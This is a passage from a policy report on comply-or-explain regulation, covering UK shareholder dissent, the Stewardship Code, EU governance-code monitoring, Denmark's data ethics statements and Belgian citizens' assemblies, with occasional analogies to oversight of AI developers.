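| Subject of the resolution | Resolutions with less than 80% support |
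|---|---|
| Executive pay | 19 |
| Authority to issue or buy back shares, and similar powers | 14 |
| Election of directors | 13 |
| Other governance matters | 4 |
| Routine business | 2 |

Some of these votes had nothing to do with poor governance. ISS and Glass Lewis supported all 14 resolutions on share capital, and Equiniti attributes the opposition mainly to who owned the shares. The director elections are better evidence of discontent with governance, because investors often voted against the chair of the remuneration committee when they were unhappy about pay.

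Companies may be exaggerating the danger of explaining a departure. In the FRC's latest sample, 39 of 100 companies departed from the code. British annual meetings usually have around 20 resolutions, so Equiniti's count probably covers about 190 companies. At the same rate, more than 70 of them would have had a departure to explain. Yet at most 13 had a director whose support fell below 80%, and some of those revolts were about pay. This is only a rough check because the two sets of companies differ, but it suggests that directors lose few votes over most departures.

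Low dissent can also mean that investors and boards settled their differences before the vote. The Investment Association's *IA Principles of Remuneration and shareholder expectations on executive remuneration* (2026), a letter to the chairs of remuneration committees, attributes investors' general support in 2026 to constructive discussions. Glass Lewis found that 10 pay reports at FTSE 350 companies met opposition of 20% or more, down from 20 reports the year before. Outsiders can't tell from the voting figures whether boards had improved their proposals or investors had become more generous.

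Investors do read explanations about pay. The Investment Association complains in its letter that companies often cite global or American competition to justify a pay rise without analysing their own markets or closest competitors. Its members want evidence specific to the company, because generic justifications make a proposal hard to judge. Pay probably gets more attention than the rest of the code because shareholders vote on it directly. They have a binding vote on the company's pay policy every three years and an advisory vote every year on what it paid, so investors who find the reasons weak have a specific resolution to oppose.

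### The end of the dissent register

In 2017 the Investment Association began keeping a public register, at the Conservative government's request, of companies in the FTSE All-Share, a broad index of London-listed companies, that had faced votes of 20% or more against a resolution. The register was meant to shame boards that kept winning votes on pay despite large minorities voting against them.

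Public embarrassment did not sway every board. Sheen's *IA warns 32 FTSE All-Share 'worst offenders' of shareholder revolts* reported that 32 companies appeared on the register for the same resolutions in both 2017 and 2018. The association wrote to tell them that they seemed not to have responded sufficiently. Some may have consulted their shareholders and still disagreed with them, which a duty to respond to dissent allows.

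In October 2025 the Labour government had the register closed. In the ministerial statement *Regulation Action Plan*, McDougall (2025) said this would remove duplication with the governance code. Companies must still respond under Provision 4, but anyone comparing them must now look up each company's statements. The trade magazine IPE reported that the Capital Markets Industry Taskforce, headed by the London Stock Exchange's chief executive, had lobbied for the closure. The taskforce also wanted to scrap the code's 20% threshold, which it called "arbitrary and distorting". The Investment Association's *Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register* (2025) accepted the decision and said the register had succeeded in encouraging boards to engage.

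The association has been less accommodating about the annual vote on pay. In September 2026 the government proposed abolishing this vote but keeping the binding one held every three years. The association replied that investors would turn to blunter methods, such as voting against individual directors. It also doubted that companies would save much time, because most of their discussions with investors concern the three-yearly vote. Railpen, the rail workers' pension fund, also objected, according to IPE. The consultation closed on 30 November 2026, and the government aims to publish the outcome within six months.

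The government intends to keep specific rules on pay disclosure so that directors do not decide what is relevant to disclose about their own pay. An AI developer choosing which of its safety test results to publish would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Asking investors to explain themselves

If shareholders neglect their part in comply-or-explain, a regulator can ask them to account for it. The FRC issued the first Stewardship Code in July 2010, after the financial crisis had shown how little many shareholders had done to restrain the boards of banks. Stewardship means looking after clients' money by monitoring companies and engaging with them. Investors applied the code's seven principles on a comply-or-explain basis. The principles included publishing a policy on stewardship and disclosing how they voted.

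Investors' statements had the same weakness as companies'. Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government in 2018, concluded that the Stewardship Code was not effective in practice. Investors could satisfy it by publishing a policy, whether or not they acted on it. He wanted the code to focus on outcomes, and said that if it kept producing only boilerplate, the government should seriously consider abolishing it.

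The FRC responded with a stricter version, the 2020 code. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* required investors to "apply and explain" 12 principles, so they could no longer opt out of one by giving a reason. They also had to report to the FRC each year on what they had done in the previous 12 months, and the FRC listed them as signatories only if the report met its expectations. The final list had 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion under management, according to LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition*. That figure probably counts some money twice, since pension funds and fund managers can both report the same assets.

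In the next revision, the 2026 code announced in June 2025, the FRC instead promised a much lighter reporting burden. Signatories now have to update the description of their policies and governance only every four years. Linklaters' *FRC issues new streamlined Stewardship Code 2026* links the changes to a wider effort to make Britain more competitive. The new code is broader in one respect, because it includes principles written specifically for proxy advisers for the first time, as Mondaq's *New UK Stewardship Code 2026 published by the Financial Reporting Council* explains.

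By July 2026 the FRC had accepted 191 organisations under the new code, according to *FRC publishes latest UK Stewardship Code signatories list* (Umesh, 2026). Because 2026 is a transition year and the old list remains open to those renewing, this does not mean that a third of signatories had left. In November the FRC reported that about 70% of signatories' reports had become shorter, by 20% on average. It praised the reports' case studies of engagement with companies but wanted more on how investors oversee the outside managers they hire. Shorter reports are easier to read, but their length is weak evidence of whether investors challenge more boards.

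The Stewardship Code also does not reduce the free-rider problem. An investor that signs still pays the full cost of questioning a company and keeps a small part of the gain. Clients could reward good stewardship by moving their money to better stewards, but they would first have to read and compare stewardship reports, which takes time and benefits each client very little.

### Whether a regulator should judge explanations

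A public body could judge companies' explanations, since nobody has much reason to do so on everyone else's behalf. Keay, a professor of company law at Leeds, examined whether a regulator should have the power to decide if companies really comply with the code and if those that do not comply have given adequate explanations. He argues that the idea is worth considering partly because small shareholders lack influence, large ones may be unable to sell, and many find that their stake does not justify the cost of monitoring.

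Shrives and Brennan, who also studied the quality of explanations, argue in the magazine Board Agenda that shareholders are apathetic even when explanations are plainly insufficient, and that this apathy keeps the explanations poor. They recommend that the FRC set up a body with powers to monitor explanations, modelled on the panel that oversaw the quality of companies' financial statements. Such a body would read each explanation once on everyone's behalf, and could act before a company's profits fell.

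The best argument for leaving enforcement to the market is that a regulator has the wrong incentives. The public will blame it if it accepts a board's reasons and the company later fails, but few people will notice if it rejects good reasons and the company suffers. A regulator would therefore tend to reject anything unusual, and the code would gradually become a binding rule. Companies would also copy any wording the regulator had accepted, so boilerplate would gain official approval. Shareholders may judge badly, but they lose money both when a company is badly run and when it follows a rule that does not suit it. Keay records that the FRC opposed a greater role for regulators when the European Commission raised the idea in 2011.

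That argument is strong against a regulator that rules on whether a family's business contacts justify giving one person two jobs, but much weaker where no business judgement is involved. A regulator does not need to know how to run a company to see that the company gave no reason for departing from the code, or that it claimed full compliance when its chair had served for 20 years. The regulator could also demand the facts behind a company's reasons, such as the date of the last outside review of the board, without having to approve those reasons. The FRC already makes a harder judgement when it decides whether an investor's stewardship report is good enough for the signatory list.

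## Governance codes in the EU: monitors, courts and the quality of explanations

Britain leaves shareholders to decide whether a company's explanation is good enough. EU countries apply the same comply-or-explain rule, but some have given courts, securities regulators or specialist committees a role in enforcing it. Their experience helps show whether outside monitors get companies to give better explanations or only to comply more often.

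### One duty, many codes

EU law requires listed companies to explain departures from a governance code, but each country has its own code. The duty dates from a 2006 directive and is now in Article 20 of a 2013 directive on company accounts. A listed company must publish an annual corporate governance statement that names the code it applies, identifies the parts it departs from and gives its reasons. A company that applies none of the code's provisions must explain that too. Wymeersch (2013), in *European Corporate Codes and Their Effectiveness*, points out that the directive does not require companies to describe how they comply, so a company that follows the whole code can simply say so.

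The codes differ partly because company law differs too. In Germany, a supervisory board oversees a separate management board, while an Irish company has one board of executives and outside directors. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the EU's rules as comprehensive on paper and fragmented in practice, though it considers some of the divergence natural and often valuable.

The reporting duty also varies by country. ecoDa, the European confederation of directors' associations, surveyed the EU's members and Norway soon after 2014. According to its report, *Corporate Governance Compliance and Monitoring Systems across the EU*, about 60% of the countries required companies to report on their whole code. In the others, a company that says nothing about a provision may not have had to report on it.

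### The RiskMetrics study

In 2009 the European Commission published a study of how well corporate governance codes were monitored and enforced. It hired RiskMetrics, which then owned the proxy adviser ISS, to lead the research. The team examined 270 listed companies in 18 countries and ran two surveys, one of directors' institutes and business associations and one of shareholders, according to the abstract in *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance* from GUBERNA, the Belgian directors' institute.

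The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) reports that companies did not sufficiently explain over 60% of their departures from governance codes. Some said only that they had departed from the code, while others gave very limited reasons or general ones unrelated to their own circumstances. Fewer than 40% of departures were adequately explained, which is close to the share of specific explanations that Shrives and Brennan found in Britain in 2011/12. Only a quarter of the investors surveyed were satisfied with what companies told them.

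RiskMetrics nevertheless recommended keeping comply-or-explain, which regulators, companies and investors broadly supported. It blamed the poor results on weak disclosure and on shareholders, only a small minority of whom were active. It suggested giving a stronger role to auditors and to bodies that monitor the whole market, and applying comply-or-explain to institutional investors.

Most respondents also wanted stronger rights to vote on companies' governance statements. British shareholders have no vote of this kind.

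### What an explanation should contain

The European Commission took up the findings in a consultation paper, *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011). It acknowledged that the whole framework assumes that shareholders engage with companies, while the evidence suggested that most were passive and often interested only in short-term profits. A large majority of respondents wanted companies to be required to give better explanations.

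The result was a recommendation, the European Commission's *On the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014). It asks a company to name each provision it has departed from and then to:

- explain in what way it has departed
- give its reasons
- describe how the company reached the decision
- say when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary
- describe any measure it has taken instead, and how that measure serves the purpose of the provision or of the code, or good governance in the company

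A company can explain a departure from a code in a way that lets readers check almost every part of the explanation. Suppose the code recommends at least four independent directors and the company has three. It could say that the fourth left in October to join one of its suppliers, and that the nomination committee advised against a hurried replacement and the board agreed in November. It could add that it will propose a candidate at its May meeting and that, until then, all three independent directors must approve any contract with its largest shareholder.

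The list largely matches the FRC's five criteria in Britain, but it also includes an account of how the company made the decision. Such an account would be particularly useful from AI developers. If a developer released a model against an evaluator's advice, outsiders would want to know whether its safety staff had agreed to the release or the chief executive had overruled them.

Under the recommendation, the bodies that write codes should also distinguish between provisions that companies must follow, provisions they can depart from with an explanation, and provisions that are purely voluntary. Companies should avoid standardised language and put their explanations where readers can easily find them.

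None of this is binding. The Commission asked for efficient monitoring within each country's existing arrangements and invited governments to report by April 2015 on what they had done. But in the same package it proposed legislation to give shareholders a vote on directors' pay and on a company's largest deals with its own insiders.

The Commission was also inconsistent about whether explanations had improved since 2009. Its impact assessment concluded that they had not improved significantly, based on the Commission's own analysis and on discussions with a network of national code bodies, covering 15 countries. The preamble to the recommendation, dated the same day, refers to "gradual improvement" but gives no figures.

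### The 2025 study for the Commission

Thomadakis, Sproge and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject for the Commission in *Study on the effectiveness of the framework for corporate governance*. They compared the law in Germany, France, Poland, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Croatia, Portugal and Latvia. They read 100 corporate reports, collected 96 survey responses and held 18 interviews.

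Almost all the companies followed the formal rules. In 97 of the 100 reports, the company named the governance code it was subject to. But the review of governance statements covered features such as this and where the statement appeared, not how well companies explained their departures from the code. It therefore cannot show whether the RiskMetrics figure of over 60% has changed.

The study gives more detail on another part of the statement, which covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Of the 100 reports, 91 included a statement on whether the controls were effective, but some of these gave little information. One company's board wrote that it had "no information that would suggest" its systems were inadequate or ineffective, which a board could truthfully write without having checked. Half of the reports did not mention any measures against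 fraud.

Companies could also say how much assurance they were giving that their controls worked. Only 32 did so, including every Dutch company in the sample. Nearly all used the phrase "reasonable assurance", and none of the reports cited an external auditor as the source of that assurance. The phrase generally meant that managers or the audit committee had assessed the company's own systems. Dutch practice shows that companies can consistently include a particular statement, but the statement may still be boilerplate.

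Most survey respondents thought that complying with a code improved company reporting. Many of them were directors, auditors or stock exchanges, whose own work was under discussion. Of six organisations with a particular interest in governance, four rated companies in their country as mostly compliant, one as fully compliant and one as partly compliant.

Penalties in the ten countries vary widely, and some are severe. Italian directors face three to eight years in prison for false information in company reports. In Germany, an incorrect management report can bring five years in prison or a fine of up to €10 million. An Irish company can be fined €5,000 if its annual report does not give a true and fair view. These penalties are for false, misleading or missing reports, so a company that truthfully discloses a departure from the code but gives a weak reason for it is unlikely to face them.

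Thomadakis and colleagues favoured updating national codes and, in time, the 2014 recommendation, rather than introducing new EU legislation, partly because of the cost of stricter rules. Half of the companies surveyed thought the costs of stricter governance policies would outweigh the benefits, but companies had a reason to say so because they would bear those costs.

### The German declaration

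Under Section 161 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act, the management and supervisory boards of a listed company must declare every year whether the company has followed the code's recommendations and is still following them. Until 2009 they only had to name the recommendations they did not follow, but now they must also give reasons. Thomadakis and colleagues single out Germany as particularly diligent about the justifications companies give.

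Shareholders can challenge a false declaration in court. In February 2009 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in a case that shareholders had brought against Deutsche Bank. The code recommended that the supervisory board tell the general meeting about conflicts of interest among its members, and the board had not disclosed one. The court held that boards break the law if their declaration is wrong on a significant point, or if they fail to correct it when it becomes wrong. Shareholders can then have a court annul the vote in which the general meeting approves the directors' conduct over the year. That vote does not release directors from claims for damages, so its annulment mainly embarrasses them.

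Judges elsewhere in Europe have given shareholders less help. Wymeersch, who surveyed the law up to mid-2012, found that courts had generally not treated codes as binding or let third parties derive rights from them. He also thought an investor seeking damages would probably fail because it would be so hard to prove that a false governance statement had caused a loss.

The German approach suits the part of the rule that requires a true declaration, because a court can judge whether the declaration is true. The threat of a lawsuit gives boards a good reason to admit departures, including borderline ones, but much less reason to explain them well. It could even discourage detail, since every additional fact might be wrong.

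In the 2025 study, German companies were among those whose internal controls were described in most detail, but the declaration may not be the reason. German law separately requires listed companies to have effective control systems, and auditors must assess whether those systems can identify risks that threaten the company's survival. Under a similar law, an AI developer could be punished for falsely claiming to have followed an evaluator's recommendation, but the law would do little about a weak reason for rejecting it.

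### The Dutch monitoring committee

The Netherlands has a committee that promotes its governance code and regularly assesses how well companies explain departures from it. The committee has also studied the investors who are supposed to read those explanations. In research that the European Commission cites, 56% of the institutional investors surveyed and all of the asset managers used proxy advisers, and they deviated only slightly from the advice. They rated how carefully they checked that advice at 8.3 out of 10 for Dutch companies and 3.4 for foreign ones. Foreign investors held about 44% of the value of the EU's listed companies at the time, so even careful explanations may often have gone to investors who relied on a proxy adviser to read them. A national monitor could be especially useful to foreign investors if it published its judgements in a language they understood.

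Monitors do not always agree on how far companies have implemented a code. Wymeersch notes that in some countries another organisation, such as the Dutch investors' association VEB, published noticeably lower figures, and he suggests that the result may depend on who is counting. Different definitions of compliance could explain part of the gap. A monitor that counts every explained departure as compliance will report a higher figure than an investors' group that rejects poor explanations.

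Some evidence suggests that Dutch explanations were relatively good. Press coverage of the RiskMetrics study listed the Netherlands with France, Sweden and the UK as the countries whose companies best explained their departures from the codes. A later comparison, *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK* (2014), has a less favourable subtitle, "Insufficient explanations and an empirical analysis".

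### Regulators and stock exchanges as monitors

Croatia's securities regulator, HANFA, sends listed companies two questionnaires every year, as Thomadakis and colleagues describe. In the first, which is public, a company says whether it complies with each provision of the governance code. The second covers the company's practices in detail, including ownership, pay and risk management. HANFA then calculates a compliance score for each section of the code and publishes each company's scores in a table.

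This makes companies easy to compare, and a board can see when its rivals score higher. But the score rewards good explanations only if a well-explained departure earns more than an unexplained one. Otherwise the easiest way to improve the score is to comply, whether or not the provision suits the company.

France's securities regulator reports each year on a selection of companies. The Stockholm Stock Exchange covers all its listed companies in rotation, according to Board Agenda. Rotation is cheaper than checking every company every year, and each company still knows it will be checked.

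Monitoring by a regulator may not be enough to produce good explanations. The securities regulators in Spain and Portugal were already publishing reports on companies' governance by 2009, yet the press coverage that praised Dutch explanations put Spanish and Portuguese ones among the worst, along with those from Denmark and Hungary. The regulators may have been checking mainly whether companies complied, or they may have stepped in because reporting was already poor.

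Portugal has since gained a second monitor, its corporate governance institute, which has published an annual report on compliance with the national code since 2019. Even so, half of the Portuguese companies in the 2025 study did not mention the role of internal audit or give specifics about how they managed risk. One Portuguese interviewee blamed an inflexible code for redundant information, particularly about pay. Annual monitoring had clearly not made these companies' reports complete, though the sample was small and the study did not test explanations for departures from the code.

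### Whether monitoring improves explanations

Compliance with governance codes has risen across Europe, probably in part because of monitoring. ecoDa found a clear upward trend, led by larger companies, and respondents said that monitoring, dialogue and peer pressure had helped. The respondents were involved in the system, and ecoDa's members represent directors, but their view fits what happened in Britain, where companies reported fewer departures from the code for most of the period in which the FRC was checking them.

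The evidence on explanations is much weaker, partly because so few monitors read them. In ecoDa's survey, nearly a third of countries had no monitoring at all. In many of the others, the market regulator checked only that the information was there and that none of it was misleading or untrue. Only 15 countries reported analysing the content of governance reports. When monitors criticised the quality of a company's explanations, they often did so in private, so investors could not learn from the criticism.

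Belgium has tried harder than most countries to improve companies' explanations. Its governance committee commissioned a study of explanations and in 2012 issued practical advice based on the results. It advised companies to say which of their own features justified a departure from the code, in enough detail for readers to assess it, and to state when a temporary departure would end. The 2023 edition of the Belgian monitoring study found that companies largely complied with the code and had few departures to explain. GUBERNA's *About the monitoring studies* interprets this as limited use of the code's flexibility and says earlier editions had found the same.

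Belgian companies may have learned to write good explanations and then rarely needed them, or they may have found it easier to comply than to meet the higher standard for explanations. Advice on good explanations makes poor ones easier to spot, so it makes departing from the code harder even for a company with a good reason. ecoDa reports that investors and proxy advisers add to the pressure to comply, as they do in Britain.

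This gives some support to critics of official monitoring. *Action Plan* (2014), from the German think tank cep, argued that such monitoring undermines comply-or-explain, which depends on companies deciding for themselves. Even a monitor that cannot overrule boards can have this effect. If it publishes a list of companies that depart from the code, and newspapers treat it as a list of bad companies, boards will comply to stay off it.

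A proper test would follow companies before and after a monitor began grading their explanations, and compare them with similar companies that had no monitor. None of these studies does that. On present evidence, outside monitoring probably raises compliance, but it has not been shown to improve explanations. Any improvement is likely to depend on whether the monitor reads the explanations and publishes its assessment of them. A body that monitored AI developers should therefore report well-explained refusals separately from unexplained ones. If it counted only how many recommendations each developer accepted, developers would have a reason to accept them all formally, whether or not they meant to follow them.

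### Companies with a controlling shareholder

In Britain, a listed company typically has many investors who each own a small part of it and know only what the board tells them. In much of continental Europe, and especially in Central and Eastern Europe, one family, company or government often owns enough shares to control the general meeting. Such an owner can choose the directors and question them directly, so it does not need the explanation in the annual report. It may even have made the decision that the board is explaining.

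The other shareholders do need the explanation, but they cannot do much with it. If one owner has 55% of the votes, the rest can all vote against a director and still lose. An owner can hold a majority of the votes with less than half of the shares, because Swedish law allows one share to carry up to ten times as many votes as another. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 votes and the other shareholders have 90.

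Minority shareholders can still raise a matter in public. An owner of 2% of the shares in Portugal, 2.5% in Italy or 5% in Germany can put an item on the agenda of the general meeting, according to Thomadakis and colleagues. Minority shareholders can also sell their shares, and if enough do, the share price falls. That hurts a controlling shareholder who wants to sell some shares or raise new capital, but matters much less to one who plans neither.

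Wymeersch found it "quite striking" that companies with concentrated ownership also adopted governance codes. This may be partly because, as he thought, boards generally saw reporting as a way to build confidence in themselves and the business. But implementation was considerably lower on controversial subjects, above all directors' pay, and several countries eventually replaced voluntary provisions on pay with law.

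The Commission likewise wanted more than an explanation where a controlling shareholder's interests conflict with other shareholders', for example when a listed company buys a building from the family that controls it, perhaps at too high a price. Its 2014 package proposed an independent opinion for important deals and a shareholder vote for the largest ones. A vote protects the minority only if the family cannot take part, but an independent opinion is useful even when the minority has no power. For an AI developer controlled by its founder, the equivalent would be an external evaluation that the company had to obtain and publish before releasing a model.

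## Denmark's data ethics statement

Since 2021, a comply-or-explain rule has required large Danish companies to describe their data ethics policy in the annual report or explain why they have none. The law does not say what the policy should contain, whereas a governance code lists provisions, so a company reporting against one knows what it is departing from.

Data ethics concerns choices about data that go beyond legal duties. One Danish company, for example, kept a list of products for its recommendation software to ignore, so that customers would not see suggestions based on intimate purchases. It had done this for years before it had to report on data ethics.

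### Section 99 d

Folketinget, the Danish parliament, passed the rule on 26 May 2020 in *Forslag til Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2020). It became Section 99 d of the Financial Statements Act, the law on company accounts, and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2021. *Denmark*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, described it as presumably the first law of its kind in the world.

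A company with a data ethics policy must describe the policy and the company's work on data ethics. A company without one must explain why. A group of companies can make one statement for all its members. A subsidiary covered by a group statement must name the parent company and say where to find the statement.

The duty covers listed and state-owned companies of any size, and other companies if they are large. The March 2026 version of the Act, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af årsregnskabsloven*, counts a company as large if it exceeds two of three limits for two years running: 195 million kroner in assets, 391 million kroner in turnover and 250 full-time employees. The two financial limits are about a quarter higher than when the duty began, which has probably released some companies from it. The duty's central wording has not changed since parliament passed it in 2020.

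That wording does not define data ethics, set minimum content for a policy or specify what makes an explanation adequate, so a company complies by having any policy.

### Why the content was left open

*Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018), by the Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics, proposed the rule as the fourth of its nine recommendations. The group's 12 members included the chief executives of the telecoms company TDC and the retailer Matas, academics, and a co-founder of a data ethics think tank. They modelled the rule on a duty to report on social responsibility, which had applied to about 1,200 of Denmark's biggest companies since 2009.

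The group thought nobody yet agreed on how a company should work responsibly with data. If each company declared its own policy, the state could avoid "pre-defining what the company should do". Pressure would instead come from the market, including investors and suppliers.

This was a reasonable argument in 2018, because a builder and a telecoms company hold very different data, and a detailed code might have suited neither. But the group did say that data ethics meant companies had responsibilities beyond data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

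The group also drafted nine questions for a voluntary oath, including how a company ensures that it does not use data to mislead users or create addiction, and whom its decisions put at a disadvantage. Parliament could have required companies to answer each question or say why they had not, but it put neither the questions nor the group's definition into Section 99 d.

### What the annual reports contained

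*Dataetik i store danske virksomheder 2023* (2024), by Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, examines the results. The agency collected 3,673 annual reports, filed in 2022 and 2023 and each covering the previous financial year. No earlier study had included every large company.

The agency used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to do most of the reading. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Bilag*, the annex on methods, describes the steps. Software searched each report for terms such as "dataetik" and extracted the surrounding text. GPT-4 then picked out the statement on data ethics and answered a fixed set of questions about it. If a company in the 2023 group only referred to a policy published elsewhere, an employee searched for it. Staff also classified 100 randomly chosen statements by hand, and their answers on whether the company had a policy matched GPT-4's every time.

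| Companies and year of filing | Reports | Had a policy | Explained why not | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large companies, 2022 | 1,791 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| All large companies, 2023 | 1,882 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Construction, 2023 | 67 | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| Information and communication, 2023 | 64 | 70% | 11% | 19% |

In 2023, about 300 companies neither reported on a data ethics policy nor explained why they had none, and 218 of them did not mention data ethics. Some of the others referred to a policy that the agency's employee could not find. If all 300 had no policy, nearly a third of the companies without one gave no explanation. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that British companies gave no explanation for about a sixth of their departures from a much more demanding code.

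Information and communication companies were the most likely to have a policy, as one would expect of businesses that rely on data. They were also twice as likely as construction companies to neither have a policy nor explain why not, though the difference was only about 12 companies to six.

The overall shares barely moved between the two years. British companies, by contrast, moved steadily from explaining to complying in the years that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied. One year is a short time to see a trend, but there is no sign in the Danish figures that companies felt much pressure to adopt a policy.

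### The same answer as a policy and as an excuse

By the agency's count, 53% of the companies that explained why they had no policy gave compliance with the GDPR as a reason, and 49% gave the reason that they did not use AI. Among the policies that companies did have, 91% drew on the GDPR according to the agency's summary, or 92% according to its main text, and 30% mentioned AI.

These figures are imprecise because the agency used broad definitions. It told GPT-4 to count the GDPR as a company's reason for having no policy whenever the company mentioned data protection, personal data or anything similar. A company that wrote only that it held little personal data could therefore be among the 53%. The questions about AI also covered data analysis and algorithms. Comparing GPT-4's answers with those of staff would not reveal this problem if the staff used the same definitions.

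Even so, the overlap is large enough to show what went wrong. Suppose one company writes that it handles personal data in line with the GDPR and calls this its data ethics policy, while another writes the same thing and concludes that it needs no policy. The first has complied and the second has explained, but both have said only that they obey a law they have to obey anyway, so neither has addressed data ethics as the expert group defines it.

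Some companies gave more detail without being required to. In 22% of policies, the company took a position on what data it collected or how it used, stored or deleted them. In 17%, it said that it did not sell customers' data or share them with third parties. A former employee or business partner could contradict a false claim of this kind. GPT-4 also found ethical considerations in 36% of the explanations for having no policy, so some companies had thought about data ethics before deciding against a policy.

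### What companies did with their policies

Two years earlier, Erhvervsstyrelsen, the Danish business authority, had studied the first round of statements in *Store danske virksomheders arbejde med dataetik* (2022). Its staff read 100 randomly chosen annual reports and interviewed people at 12 companies. They found that 63 of the 100 companies had a policy, while the digital agency's figure for the same year was 50%.

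The digital agency warns that the two results are not directly comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that the earlier study had no separate group for companies that said nothing. It counted 63 companies with a policy, seven that planned one and 30 that did not want one. Leaving the silent companies out of the agency's figures raises the share with a policy from 50% to 59%. The earlier study sampled only 100 companies, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.

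The earlier study is more useful for seeing what companies did after writing their policies. Only five of the 100 companies had set concrete goals and taken steps to make data ethics part of their work. About a third mentioned their management, but mostly to say it had formally approved the policy.

The interviews help explain this. In several companies a single lawyer had written the policy, often the one who handled GDPR compliance. One interviewee had not yet sent the policy round the company because more urgent work had come up. Another called the requirement an administrative burden and said the policy only described what the company already did.

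Other companies got more out of the rule. Some brought together staff from IT, marketing, human resources and other departments to write the policy, and some set up committees that kept meeting to discuss ethical dilemmas. One interviewee thought the policy itself had created no value but the discussion about it had been very good. The Danish government said it wanted the rule to make companies reflect on their use of data, and in these companies it seems to have done so.

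Most of the roughly 40 companies that the authority approached did not agree to be interviewed. The 12 that were interviewed all had a policy and were probably more interested in data ethics than the average large company. Even so, most of them had done little to put their policies into practice. Neither study examined how companies handled data, which may be better or worse than their statements suggest. The studies also have no figures from before the law, so they cannot show how many of the policies exist because of it.

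### Who checks the statements

Erhvervsstyrelsen also supervises company accounts, and received about 344,000 annual reports in 2025, according to its *Årsberetning 2025* (2026). Software checks every report for certain errors when a company files it, and caseworkers then examine a selection, chosen by risk or by theme. The main aim is to prevent fraud and to keep accounts correct for the lenders and investors who rely on them. Leaving out the paragraph on data ethics does not make the accounts incorrect or help anyone use them for fraud.

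Listed companies get closer attention. Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator, says that it and Erhvervsstyrelsen selected reports from 11% of listed companies for their 2025 checks, which covered financial and sustainability reporting.

The law has changed little since the 2024 analysis. Banks and other financial companies, which fall outside the Act, came under a similar duty in 2023 and were due to make their first statements in 2024. Landbrug & Fødevarer's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2026) describes a further amendment to the Act, which concerns sustainability reporting and is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027. The digital agency said it would use its findings to improve its guidance to companies.

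Companies file their reports in a digital format with a label for the data ethics statement, so those that leave it out would be easy to find. The agency's first keyword search identified 218 reports without a statement. But the agency published only totals, and it left the smallest industries out of its comparison so that nobody could identify individual companies. A Danish customer who wants to know which companies ignored the duty has to repeat the search. In Croatia, the securities regulator publishes each listed company's name and governance score.

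### No standard to judge by and no reader with power

The expert group had relied on the market to reward good policies and punish bad ones. But in 2025 listed companies filed only 104 of the annual reports under the Act, while the data ethics analysis covered 1,882 companies. Roughly 19 in 20 of the companies required to report therefore have no stock market investors who could sell their shares over a bad statement. The people whose data are at stake are mostly customers and employees, who do not elect the board.

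One interviewee in the 2022 study said that the board focused on risks and gave data ethics no priority because it saw no risk in it. Another company and its customers both expected their contracts to include responsible data handling. Business customers can refuse to sign, which gives them a power over the company that ordinary readers of its annual report lack.

Even a reader with more power would have had trouble using the statements. The digital agency collected all of them and could classify them, but it did not judge whether any explanation was adequate, because the law set no requirements to judge it against. The agency could count the companies that mentioned the GDPR, but it had no basis for saying that this was the wrong answer.

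Denmark had neither a content standard nor a reader strong enough to hold companies to account, so its experience cannot show which of the two mattered more. Britain is a partial comparison. Its code had definite provisions, and companies changed their conduct on some of them even though shareholders often ignored their explanations. A definite standard may therefore have some effect even when readers pay little attention. But British shareholders could at least vote, unlike most readers of a Danish data ethics statement.

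An AI law could easily repeat the Danish design. If it required developers to publish a policy on external evaluation or explain why they had none, a developer could comply by writing that it takes testing seriously and follows all applicable laws. That statement would not be enough if the law required developers to respond to a specific recommendation, such as giving outside evaluators four weeks with each new model before release.

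## Public bodies that must answer citizens' assemblies or accident investigators

A duty to respond gives an organisation specific recommendations from outsiders to answer, whereas Danish companies had to explain why they lacked a policy whose content nobody had specified. The organisation must reply publicly to each recommendation by a deadline, either accepting it or giving reasons for refusing. Some public bodies must reply in this way to citizens' assemblies, and others to accident investigators or coroners.

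### The citizens' dialogue in German-speaking Belgium

Belgium's German-speaking Community has about 80,000 residents and its own parliament. In February 2019, that parliament voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council (Carnegie UK, 2026). Its members have all sat in a citizens' assembly. The council chooses the topics for new assemblies and later follows up on their recommendations. Politicians can suggest topics but do not decide them.

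An assembly's members present their recommendations in public to the relevant parliamentary committee. The committee and the responsible minister then say whether and how they will carry out each one, and must justify any refusal. The assembly's members return to discuss the reply. Within a year of that discussion, the committee invites them to another public meeting on what has happened since. Clarenne, in *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective*, stresses that the assembly cannot make binding decisions. Parliament only has to debate each recommendation and give an opinion on it.

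Between the meetings, the council's permanent secretariat reports on progress, and parliament's rules require the government to do the same. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* points out that most similar processes leave no organised group of citizens to check what politicians do afterwards.

By 2024, four assemblies had completed the procedure. Parliament had adopted 41 of their recommendations in full or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies. The first assembly, on care, made 14 recommendations, and seven had some effect. One asked for cheaper training for nurses, and the government set up scholarships that students must repay if they later work in the profession elsewhere. Care homes also gained councils of residents' relatives. The housing assembly accounts for another 20 of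 the 41. That leaves 14 for the assemblies on inclusive education and digitalisation, although the inclusive education assembly alone had made 31 recommendations.

It is hard to tell how many of these changes the assemblies caused. The government raised pay in the care sector by about 12% after the first assembly asked for attractive working conditions, but it might have done so anyway because the region was short of nurses.

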